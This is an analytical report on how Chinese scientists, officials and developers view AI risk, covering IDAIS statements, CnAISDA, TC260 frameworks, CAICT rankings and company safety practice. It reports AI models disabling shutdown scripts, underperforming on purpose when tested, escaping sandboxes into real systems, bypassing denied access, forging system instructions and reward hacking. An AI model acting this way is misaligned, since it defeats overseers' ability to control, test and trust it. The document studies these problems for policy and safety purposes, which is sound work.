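Gao Wen considers artificial general intelligence a distant possibility, which is a reasonable ground for working on other things. Researchers and money are limited, and problems with current systems are easier to study than problems with systems nobody has built. But some failures of control may not require general intelligence, as Fangcun AI's shutdown tests on a DeepSeek model suggest.

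Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, told journalists in Shanghai on 17 September 2026 that American developers might perceive risks that Chinese developers cannot. He said the Americans have enormous computing power and that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are. He concluded that Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too, while balancing development against risk management. *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, a Reuters report in The Standard, quotes his remarks.

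Xu claimed that people who have never worked with the most capable models have less reason to be alarmed by them, not that the American fears were imaginary. Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, reports that an Oxford researcher agreed with this premise. The premise also fits the difference between company staff and academics in the interviews by Field and colleagues. If Xu is right, some Chinese scepticism reflects what researchers have been able to observe, and should fade as Chinese models improve.

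There is already evidence that the gap in experience is smaller than Xu suggested. In a newspaper column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) cites a finding by the American company Frontier Security that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, during cybersecurity testing. This is clearly the sort of behaviour that worries American developers. Thorbecke also mentions a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder Liang Wenfeng, that describes agents' behaviour as potentially "untrustworthy", though that could mean only that agents make mistakes. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that many Westerners also underestimate China's progress in recursive self-improvement, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

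Xu's conclusion is harder to defend than his premise. Engineers do learn things from direct experience that they cannot learn from a report, and a company that has never seen a model break out of a test may build weak barriers. But Chinese developers could also learn from published accounts of American incidents, and OpenAI had promised that same week to disclose unexpected model behaviour regularly. Building more powerful models until the risk becomes noticeable is dangerous if one of the risks is an irreversible loss of control.

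Other Chinese critics think a slowdown would mainly benefit American companies. Hall, Pan and Baptista attribute this argument to state media and unnamed researchers in *L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques*, a longer version of the Reuters report. The critics are right that a general slowdown could preserve the American lead, but the effect depends on who slows down. If an American company is a year ahead of a Chinese one and both stop for six months, the American company is still a year ahead. If only the American company stops, the Chinese one can catch up by as much as six months.

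However, who would benefit from a slowdown is a separate question from whether the danger is real. A company can sincerely fear an accident and also enjoy being ahead. A wish to protect American companies also doesn't easily explain the warnings from Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng, which all came years before the 2026 calls for a slowdown.

### The IDAIS statements

Many of the Chinese scientists who warn about AI risk have also signed joint warnings with foreign colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the series. The table counts the names listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

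| Meeting | Main subject of the statement | Signatories | From institutions in mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and regulation | 19 | 4 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines for AI development | 24 | 13 |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safety as a global public good | 31 | 11 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception and loss of control | 32 | 15 |

The Oxford signatories wrote that AI may pose an existential risk, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by CHAI, Russell's research centre. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. That is far more than others have proposed. Concordia AI reports that a speaker at one of its forums suggested 10%. The signatories also wanted any AI system that crossed certain red lines to be shut down immediately,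 along with every copy, which would be practically impossible for an open-weight model.

In Beijing the signatories specified red lines that would prohibit the development of AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. IDAIS reports that senior Chinese officials responded enthusiastically when the scientists presented the proposal the next day. Fudan and Shanghai AI Lab later reached conflicting verdicts on self-replication, which showed that the agreement was less precise than it looks.

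The Venice signatories asked for international agreements on AI emergencies, a requirement that developers demonstrate that their systems are safe, and research into how to verify safety claims. They also wrote in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that "experts agree" AI that matches and surpasses human intelligence is likely within the coming decades. The AI Impacts surveys give this claim some support, but the agreement of 31 people who accepted an invitation to discuss AI risk cannot establish it.

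By July 2025 the signatories had come to see loss of control as a present problem as well as a future one. In the Shanghai statement they wrote that some existing AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They called for thorough testing before and after release, research into systems that are safe by design, and red lines that an international body could help to verify. The earlier Beijing red lines mostly concern what an AI system is able to do. The Shanghai ones concern what it must never do, which makes them easier to apply because an inspector would look for a forbidden act rather than argue about a hidden ability.

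The most recent meeting was in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell among the signatories. This time they focused on criminals and terrorists. They predicted that groups with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow. The first prediction can be checked in April 2027. They listed loss of control only among the later dangers for which the world should prepare. The change of subject may reflect rapid progress in AI's hacking abilities, but it also makes political sense, because both governments can oppose terrorists without accusing each other.

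The full text, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), also contains a proposal that could be costly for Chinese companies. The signatories wanted governments and developers to set thresholds for dangerous cyber capability, backed by a legal agreement. A model that reached a threshold would have to be tested, and its release might be delayed. They considered delay especially important for open-weight models because their release is irreversible. Yao and Zhang thus endorsed restrictions on open-weight releases, which Fu had defended a year earlier and which are a particular strength of Chinese companies.

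### Who signs, and who does not

In its account of the first four meetings, IDAIS gives no criteria for choosing participants. The participants drafted the statements at the meetings and then signed them, so people who weren't invited had no chance to agree or disagree. The hosts' staff are well represented. Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted the 2025 meeting, and five of its 15 Chinese signatories worked at one of them. Three more of the 32 signatories worked for the Safe AI Forum.

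The same people also sign repeatedly. The first four statements carry 43 signatures from people at Chinese institutions, but these come from only 25 people. Seven of them were at Tsinghua and account for 17 of the signatures. Only Yao signed all four. Treating each statement as separate evidence of Chinese opinion would count some people three or four times.

Even a participant's missing signature is hard to interpret. IDAIS names Zhang Ya-Qin as a participant in Venice and Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Lab, as a participant in Shanghai, but neither is listed as a signatory for the meeting he attended. Zhang signed the two statements before Venice and the two after it, so he probably had no general objection. Zhou may have preferred not to commit his laboratory, or the list may be incomplete.

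The lists include some people with practical influence. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and a co-founder of the AI company StepFun and two CAICT officials signed in Shanghai. No one on the four lists gave DeepSeek or Alibaba as an affiliation. The statements are therefore strong evidence that a group of eminent Chinese scientists, with some allies in industry and state institutions, shares the concerns of a similar group in the West. They provide almost no information about other Chinese scientists.

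### CnAISDA

Several of the same people built CnAISDA. After the British and American governments announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, Chinese experts wanted a Chinese counterpart that could talk to them. Singer and colleagues name Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng as notable figures in the effort. In 2024, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing for the role, and people set up websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute. The solution was a network, launched in Paris in February 2025, that included most of the main contenders, so the government did not have to choose between them.

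The network brought together universities, state-backed laboratories and research bodies under the industry ministry. One unexpected member was the China Center for Information Industry Development, which had done little international work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industry's interests. Tsinghua is at the centre of the network, which uses the university's address and telephone number.

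CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad because its supporters' aims and the government's overlap there. The experts gained a recognised platform and access to foreign safety institutes. The government gained a place in discussions outside its preferred forum, the United Nations, without imposing new rules on Chinese developers during a drive for economic growth. Singer and colleagues think the government's support probably comes mostly from a wish to take part in global discussions, more than from deep concern about safety. The name was also adapted to its audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

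CnAISDA is more like a diplomatic delegation of experts than an inspection body. In June 2025, it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. The British institute, by contrast, began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA left testing to members such as Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, and had no evident power to make a developer delay a release.

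CnAISDA has since become more visible within China. In July 2025 it organised the first plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference. Huo Fupeng, an official from China's main economic planning agency, confirmed there that several institutions had established CnAISDA with government support, which Concordia AI describes as the first public confirmation by an official. In AI Frontiers that October, the three Carnegie authors still considered Chinese efforts against catastrophic frontier risk to be at a very early stage and asked whether CnAISDA was "mostly talk". A conference session doesn't settle that question, but it would be evidence of domestic influence if a Chinese developer had to pass a binding test because CnAISDA had recommended it.

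### Collecting statements

Wasil and Durgin wanted to know how experts and policymakers in China and the United States describe extreme risks from AI. For China, they first searched for 通用人工智能, the usual term for artificial general intelligence, and used the results to find further search terms, including "existential risk" (生存风险) and "alignment" (对齐). They prioritized officials and leading academics who advise the government. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated statements that had no English version. They followed a similar procedure for the United States, focusing on policymakers and testimony to government bodies.

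They looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or other threats to safety and security. They did not try to describe the debate about how likely such risks are, and they said their approach was neither systematic nor comprehensive. The results would therefore leave out even an influential scholar who considered the idea of extinction absurd.

Collecting striking warnings from Chinese AI scholars can refute the claim that nobody in China worries about extreme risk, but it can't show how common the worry is. If China had 1,000 senior AI scholars, a diligent collector would find five such warnings whether 600 of the scholars feared extinction or only 20 did, and the two collections would look the same.

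The Chinese material on safety and security is also thinner than it looks in a list of quotations. Wasil and Durgin give seven examples, and three come from a single TC260 document. Two of those three are about forbidden content, such as material that violates "core Socialist values". The third is the passage about deception and self-replication that the later draft of the national standard omitted. The other four examples are warnings from scholars (the Peking University group, Zhang, Fang and Zeng). Wasil and Durgin wrote that an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars had expressed concern about existential risk, a more cautious conclusion than some readers might draw from the quotations.

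They conclude that experts in both countries seem to share an understanding of some dangers. This is a reasonable conclusion about the experts they quoted, but not about Chinese and American experts in general, because the search selected people in both countries for acknowledging the same kinds of danger.

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is a more recent collection from MIRI, an American institute that campaigns on AI risk. MIRI set out to compile statements that show China wants to coordinate, including speeches by Xi Jinping and Li Qiang. The list is useful to someone who believes that China will never negotiate. But another writer could compile an equally accurate list of discouraging signals, starting with the official dismissals of American warnings as "fearmongering" that Thorbecke mentions.

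A better method would choose the people first and then record what each of them said about the danger, if anything. Concordia AI came closer to this when it counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance among the more than 100 smaller forums at the 2025 World AI Conference, compared with 15 the year before. Safety was the subject of at most about one in six of these forums, and that share had hardly changed even as the subject reached the main stage. The count doesn't measure how many speakers were worried about loss of control, since a forum on governance might never mention it.

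### Political and commercial pressure

The Party's control over Chinese universities does not always lead academics to play down AI risk. Yao predicted the elimination of humanity at a conference with strong government backing, and CnAISDA's launch document refers to "existential risks" in both English and Chinese. Extinction is evidently a permissible subject for someone of Yao's standing, who has received a public letter of praise from Xi, though a young lecturer might be more careful.

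Official language can also encourage warnings. After Xi spoke in 2026 about preventing loss of control, a scholar who repeated the phrase might have been expressing a conviction or following the leadership. Statements made before the leadership took up the subject, such as Fang's in 2020 and Zeng's in 2023, are better evidence of personal belief. Zheng's warning is harder to judge. He briefed the April 2025 Politburo session, which ended with an official warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges", and gave his own public warning three months later. He may have influenced the leaders, or their statement may have made it easier for him to speak.

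Chinese experts' silence is least informative on questions where the government has a clear preference. A Chinese professor can discuss the dangers of self-improving AI without departing from official language. Supporting an American proposal for a slowdown could be much riskier, because state media have described such proposals as a way to hold China back. A lack of prominent Chinese supporters would therefore be weak evidence that Chinese experts oppose a slowdown.

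Pressure in the United States is less centralised but still considerable. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The founding director of the US AI Safety Institute had resigned shortly after the change of president, and the government later removed "safety" from the institute's name. American scientists who depend on federal support have reason to notice these events, although they can criticise the government far more freely than their Chinese colleagues.

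Commercial interests affect statements in both countries. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate committee in 2023 that powerful AI could threaten humanity as a whole. A sceptic could see this as advertising the power of Anthropic's products, but it could also frighten customers and invite regulation. Thorbecke notes that Anthropic included existential dangers in its prospectus, but this is weak evidence that the company believes in them, since companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of. An Anthropic researcher resigned to give a similar warning, which is stronger evidence that he was sincere, though not necessarily that the danger is real.

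Huawei's interests affect only part of Xu's argument. It is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment used to train AI, so faster development would increase demand for its products. But Xu also said that Huawei couldn't make enough equipment for the existing domestic market, which weakens the suspicion that he was simply looking for customers. His admission that Chinese models may lag behind American ones deserves more trust than his advice to speed up, because it was unflattering to his industry.

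Academics also have interests at stake. The Oxford signatories asked governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research, and many of them would have been eligible for the money. But people who sincerely think a problem is urgent would also ask for money to solve it. Yao and Zhang's support for delaying the release of dangerous open-weight models is stronger evidence of conviction, because it goes against the interests of leading Chinese companies and offers the two scientists no obvious reward. Singer and colleagues, who based their study partly on dozens of private interviews, concluded that the experts behind CnAISDA appear to be genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks, but described the group's position as a minority one in Chinese AI policy.

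## How official and think-tank documents rank the risks

Zheng Nanning warned about AI that improves itself, and an official Chinese document published 14 months later gives a very similar warning. It also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk. Comparing what experts asked for with what officials later published is one way to find out which expert views reach policy. The comparison can't prove influence, because scientists and officials often read the same foreign research, but it shows which dangers the state will acknowledge in writing and which it puts first.

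### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), TC260's English text as copied by the European standards project SESEC, states that its aim is to promote consensus on AI safety among governments, international organisations, companies and researchers. TC260 was therefore writing partly for foreign readers, who should expect the framework to include some of their own concerns.

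The table shows how the drafters described loss of control each time. The first two descriptions come from a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, compared the other contents of the versions in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview.

| Version | Loss of control | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control | Focus on flaws in the technology and dangers in its use |
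| 2.0, September 2025 | AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power | More on employment and ethics; principles for trustworthy AI |
| 3.0, September 2026 | AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend" of learning autonomously and improving itself recursively | Separate treatment of AI agents and robots |

Some of the 2024 wording resembles the red lines that Chinese and foreign scientists had proposed in Beijing that March, which also covered self-replication and power-seeking. But TC260 had already mentioned deception and self-replication in its February 2024 guidance. The drafters could have taken the idea from earlier warnings, from foreign research or from their own colleagues, since Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab help write the committee's documents.

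The leap in the 2025 version makes the scenario harder to manage. If abilities grow gradually, a regulator can test each new model and tighten the rules as scores rise, but a leap might come between two tests. TC260 also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the CAC's website later said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival, including "AI breaking loose".

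The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) no longer treats self-accelerating AI development as purely hypothetical, saying that the trend has "already appeared" (已显现). Thorbecke summarises this as a warning about a trend that could exceed human control. The Chinese sentence is more guarded. It says only that whether the speed and direction of technical change will go beyond what people can foresee and control needs attention and vigilance. The concern here is that the development of the technology might escape control, which is different from a machine competing with people for power. Readers could take the passage as alarm about an intelligence explosion or as an ordinary worry about keeping up with a fast-moving industry. The older fear, that AI itself could escape human control, appears elsewhere in the document among the "secondary" risks, alongside AI's effects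 on society, culture and the environment.

Expert research is easier to recognise in a boxed passage on unexpected autonomous behaviour. TC260 describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, models that deliberately did worse when they detected a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real external systems. It credits "industry reports" and names no model or company. The last description fits a July 2026 incident recounted by Thorbecke, in which an OpenAI agent escaped from its evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. TC260 lists all this behaviour as a defect of current models, alongside hallucination (the invention of false information), whereas two years earlier an official could have dismissed deception by models as science fiction.

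The Chinese text also gives agents far more space than distant scenarios, with a nine-page appendix on managing agents and only about two pages on all secondary risks together. It concedes the main objection to open-weight models, that users can strip out the safeguards and the developer can't repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit them.

TC260 called promoting AI innovation and development the "first task" (第一要务) and preventing risk the starting point and ultimate purpose. An official could quote that sentence to support almost any balance between the two. TC260 also asked for research into shared norms for catastrophic risks. This is a real concession to the scientists who warn about those risks, but it doesn't commit anyone to limiting development.

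### CAICT's order of priority

CAICT was much more explicit about priorities in a 58-page report published in November 2025. Its four authors came from CAICT, the AI Industry Alliance, the industry ministry and the police ministry, according to ChinAI. The report proposed ranking risks by the severity and likelihood of harm and the maturity of the technology. The table shows the results, as given by AI Safety in China.

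| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Technological maturity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harms already visible in current systems | High | High | Already in use | High |
| Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium to low |

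CAICT gave no specific examples of the highest category. The lowest category could include risks from applications still at the proof-of-concept stage, or risks of limited scope.

It is surprising that a leaking chatbot outranks loss of control. Suppose that loss of control would do 10,000 times as much harm as a typical data leak and is 100 times less likely. Its expected harm is then

10,000 × 1/100 = 100

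times as great. Anyone who simply multiplied severity by likelihood would put loss of control first unless they thought it extraordinarily improbable. CAICT must either have thought so or have given a lot of weight to technological maturity.

The second choice is defensible because CAICT was ranking governance measures, not dangers. A ministry can order a bank to repair its chatbot this year, but it can't yet write a detailed rule for a kind of AI that nobody has built. But some precautions take years to prepare, so a government that waits for the technology to mature may start too late. CAICT partly addressed this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. "Medium to low" is therefore a judgement about timing more than a dismissal, and it depends heavily on CAICT's estimate of near-term likelihood.

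That estimate predates the incidents of summer 2026. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Such an escape is a loss-of-control problem, though far less extreme than an AI ruling the world. It should now rank near the top on CAICT's own criteria, because it is highly likely and the technology is mature.

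The low ranking doesn't seem to come from ignorance of foreign research. ChinAI found that the report cites a German security centre's work on jailbreaks, an international list of vulnerabilities in language models and Stanford's AI Index. The report also lists failures of "value alignment" among the unknown risks of more capable models. Its treatment of machine self-awareness is weaker. Its example is a case of AI agents that conversed in a non-human language, which is weak evidence of self-awareness because computers routinely exchange data in formats that people can't read.

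CAICT's attention to these subjects has also varied. ChinAI notes that CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, had categories for a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but the update for early 2025 covered only hallucination. CAICT brought loss of control back into its tests in 2026.

Other parts of the state rank the risks differently. CAICT's report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, although CAICT's president had warned about them that July. Three days after the report came out, the central government published an arms control white paper that called the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals an "increasingly prominent" risk. AI Safety in China believes this was the first document issued directly by the central government to highlight that danger. The white paper did not mention AI in its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber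 threats. China had recently co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety, so the emphasis on chemicals may reflect diplomatic activity more than a considered view that they are the worst of the four.

Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led about 40 experts in writing a separate report that month for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. They proposed international emergency procedures that could include suspending risky experiments and withdrawing models. But the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention its safety. AI Safety in China concluded that experts, not political leaders, were driving the discussion of frontier risk there. This had changed, at least in words, by July 2026, when Xi himself told the World AI Conference that AI should "always remain under human control".

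### Rules for agents and drafts of an AI law

Loss of control has come closest to regulation in documents about AI agents. In May 2026, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued the policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. It also covers poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. According to The Standard, users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and have the final say over them. This is sensible for a purchase or a medical appointment, but it will be harder to apply to an agent that takes thousands of small steps overnight, because no user could review them all.

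In April, a 90-page TC260 report on agents had identified 11 threats, mostly near-term ones such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. It also proposed limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI reads as a sign of some concern about loss of control. Version 3.0 of the framework develops this approach. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), a Korean analysis, compares the framework's appendix on agents to a personnel system. Each agent receives an identity and only the permissions it needs, a human approves its high-risk actions, and the operator cancels its credentials when the agent is taken out of service.

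The Standard reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse said would be the first of its kind in the world. Tse has a stake in this work because his organization, Concordia AI, has joined TC260's working group on AI safety. Its membership also suggests that people who worry about extreme risks can take part in drafting standards, at least where their concerns overlap with ordinary product safety.

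A general AI law is much less certain. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer. Three groups of legal scholars have published their own drafts. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of the groups, has made the boldest proposal. In an essay described by AI Safety in China, he cited leading scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival. He proposed giving the State Council legal authority to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. He intended this "safety valve" to follow a comprehensive AI law, which China doesn't have, and he acknowledged that the country's legal scholars disagree about whether it needs one yet.

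The newest draft, which scholars at Nanjing University released in April 2026, is 13 pages long, while the others are about 30 pages each. Its bans include uses of AI that harm national security, support terrorism, manipulate minors or carry out large-scale unlawful surveillance. None of the bans that Concordia AI lists covers AI systems escaping control, but this could perhaps fall under a category of high-risk activities for systems that might cause "systemic risk". The draft would also restrict the state's own use of AI. How much it would limit the state depends on words like "unlawful", since the state decides which surveillance is lawful.

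In the same month, two articles in state media argued against a unified law, one because "conditions are not ripe". By August, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, was telling a UN meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. It remains unclear whether China will pass such a law. Zhou's essay shows that a senior legal scholar in China can openly propose a power to halt AI development, but nothing in the record shows that the government has accepted the proposal.

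### Political content as a safety risk

Writing for the China Media Project, Colville argues that Chinese "safety" puts politics first. The argument rests largely on standards that the CAC released in March 2025 and that took effect that November. The standards list 31 main risks and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. Some of the risks would be familiar to any foreign safety team, but the list starts with violations of "core socialist values", which include "undermining national unity and social stability".

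According to sample questions partly written by an organisation central to the drafting, a model should recognise that advocacy of human rights can threaten state power and that democratisation in Taiwan undermines national unity. Colville asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named none and instead praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some, along with government initiatives.

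Colville sees Chinese and foreign ideas of safety as conflicting, not just differing in emphasis. He points out that some Western safety researchers count AI's ability to help authoritarian governments manipulate information as a catastrophic risk in itself. On that view, a Chinese developer who makes a model "safer" by the CAC's standard makes the world less safe, and adding a test for self-replication wouldn't change that.

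The usual reply is that a government can pursue both aims at once. Sheehan, whom Colville was answering, argued that the Chinese term had begun to include international concerns about existential risk, but he didn't claim that it had lost its political meaning. Version 3.0 of the framework fits this description, since its drafters worried about both illegal information and models that deceive their evaluators. Some of Colville's own evidence also supports the reply. He found that two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Scott Singer also contributed to the CAC's standards.

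Colville is right that foreign governments shouldn't endorse "AI safety" as China defines it without checking what the definition includes. But his evidence doesn't show that Chinese safety work on loss of control is insincere or useless, because a test of whether a model obeys a shutdown command is as informative in Beijing as in London. Political testing and work on loss of control could still compete for staff. A company that must rewrite its political test questions every month, and can't launch a product that fails them, has a strong reason to assign its best testers to those questions.

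HRIC found that Kimi K3 avoided questions about Xi Jinping and the events of 4 June 1989 but answered one about Donald Trump in detail. Models from outside China also refuse political requests. HRIC cites a July 2026 study by Meta's Oversight Board of ten leading models, some of them not Chinese. Together they refused 34% of requests for political criticism concerning countries with restrictive governments, and 14% concerning more permissive ones. Foreign models may have picked up some of this pattern from their training data, without instructions from any official.

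China's list of risks also includes foreign policy concerns. TC260 counts export controls by "individual countries" among the safety risks inherent in AI, because they can cut off chips, software and services. A chip shortage can delay a project, but it is hard to see how it would make a model behave unsafely. OhmyNews reports that the framework's principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. These passages are better evidence of China's dispute with the United States than of its experts' views on AI.

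### An American document from the same period

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, two months before TC260's second framework. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University, Yao Xu (2026) summarizes the plan's three parts as accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. (Yao Xu is not the computer scientist Andrew Yao.) The report also describes a wider American shift from preventing risks towards competitiveness. The order of the plan's contents supports this claim, though a Chinese think tank that promotes its own country's proposals has a reason to make it.

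The American plan recommends research into interpreting and controlling AI systems, and government testing of frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and new weapons. But it contains nothing like TC260's scenario of an AI that copies itself and competes with people for control. Judged by these two documents alone, the Chinese government was more worried about loss of control than the American one in 2025. It would be wrong to conclude the same about the two countries' experts, because many prominent American scientists were loudly discussing the danger that the plan left out. An official document can be a poor guide to expert opinion in a democracy too.

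The American plan also reflects political values. It told federal agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems are free from "top-down ideological bias", and called for removing references to misinformation and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk. This is far milder than the Chinese system, under which a company can't launch a product that fails the test. In the US, the company only loses a government customer. Still, politicians in both countries have used AI policy to influence what models say.

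OhmyNews draws a sharper contrast, arguing that AI risk means technology that escapes human control for the United States, and technology that disturbs the order of the state and society for China. For the American side, it cites a debate in Congress about audits of developers, shutdown switches and a ban on superintelligence. The Action Plan doesn't fit this contrast well, because the White House put innovation first, as TC260 did. The contrast may hold between particular institutions in 2026, but it oversimplifies the two countries as a whole.

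### Enforcement, money and belief

The framework is not binding, but Wen said in the state television interview that regulators can use it as a standard when they supervise a company. If they do so regularly, it could have considerable force. Counting the companies that changed a product or delayed a release because of the framework would show whether they do.

Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to check the strength of safety guardrails. His centre helped to draft version 3.0, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), so he was presumably well placed to know. If regular tests of ordinary guardrails are still lacking, systematic tests for deception are unlikely to be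 routine.

Binding rules can become considerably looser or stricter before they take effect. In April 2026, regulators finalised rules on AI companions and dropped a requirement for a person to take over when a user seemed suicidal. Providers must instead take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. That month, ten government bodies also tightened a draft on ethics reviews. Concordia AI reports that universities, research institutes and companies must now set up committees to review AI projects before they begin. The draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit". These reviews could stop a dangerous experiment, but their effect will depend on which projects count as high-risk and how independent the committees are.

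A ranking of risks is also weak evidence of spending. The CAC could assign two people to loss of control and 200 to political content without changing the framework. Staff numbers, test budgets and the computing power available to government evaluators would be much better evidence of its priorities.

It is even harder to tell whether the drafters believe what they wrote. OhmyNews counts 26 research institutes, universities and companies among the drafters of version 3.0. A text with that many contributors tends to include whatever nobody strongly opposes, so a sentence on catastrophic risk might be there because one scientist pushed for it and nobody else objected. The drafters also wrote that AI must always remain under human control, but Xi had said almost the same thing two months earlier, so they could hardly have left it out, whether or not they agreed with him.

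The same uncertainty applies to the strongest official language so far. In November 2026, the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest statement on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. But the Chinese term, 智能爆发, can also be read more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. The article doesn't call for anyone to slow down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

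## How Chinese developers test and release their models

Many of the American experts on frontier risk work at the companies that build the models. They can test a model months before anyone outside sees it, and their managers decide whether to release it. Good research at Tsinghua or Fudan will protect few people if DeepSeek and Alibaba never test their own models for dangerous abilities. Company practice is therefore the hardest test of whether Chinese and American expertise are comparable. In the latest independent ratings, three leading Chinese developers score clearly lower than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and about the same as xAI.

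### What the companies publish

By November 2025, at least 12 companies had a frontier safety framework that set out their tests and safeguards for more capable models, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The number had more than doubled that year. The frameworks differ a good deal. For example, xAI's relies heavily on benchmark scores, while Nvidia's gives more space to risks in particular fields, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

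As of June 2026, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai had not published a framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, also found no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel at any of the three. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI had offered Chinese developers a ready-made framework in 2025. Without published thresholds, outsiders can't tell which test results would make Alibaba hold a model back.

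Colville, who now works at the Australian think tank ASPI, went through Chinese developers' technical papers from 2026 for admissions that AI agents had misbehaved. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, he reports that these developers, like American ones, were struggling with reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the task its designers intended.

DeepSeek disclosed the most. It reported that a model it had denied access to GitHub, a code-sharing site, found another way to reach it. The model also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. In the DeepSeek paper that Liang Wenfeng co-wrote, "untrustworthy" might have meant ordinary mistakes, but forging instructions is much worse. In October 2026, Concordia AI also covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking by agents.

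Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in June that reward hacking cannot be patched like a software bug, because it results from training a model hard on an imperfect goal. In another paper in September, Alibaba researchers compared the company's Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai, and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox to find answers. They reported that Qwen3.8 also made such attempts, though Alibaba has an obvious reason to publish a test in which a rival does worst. They did not measure how many of the attempts succeeded.

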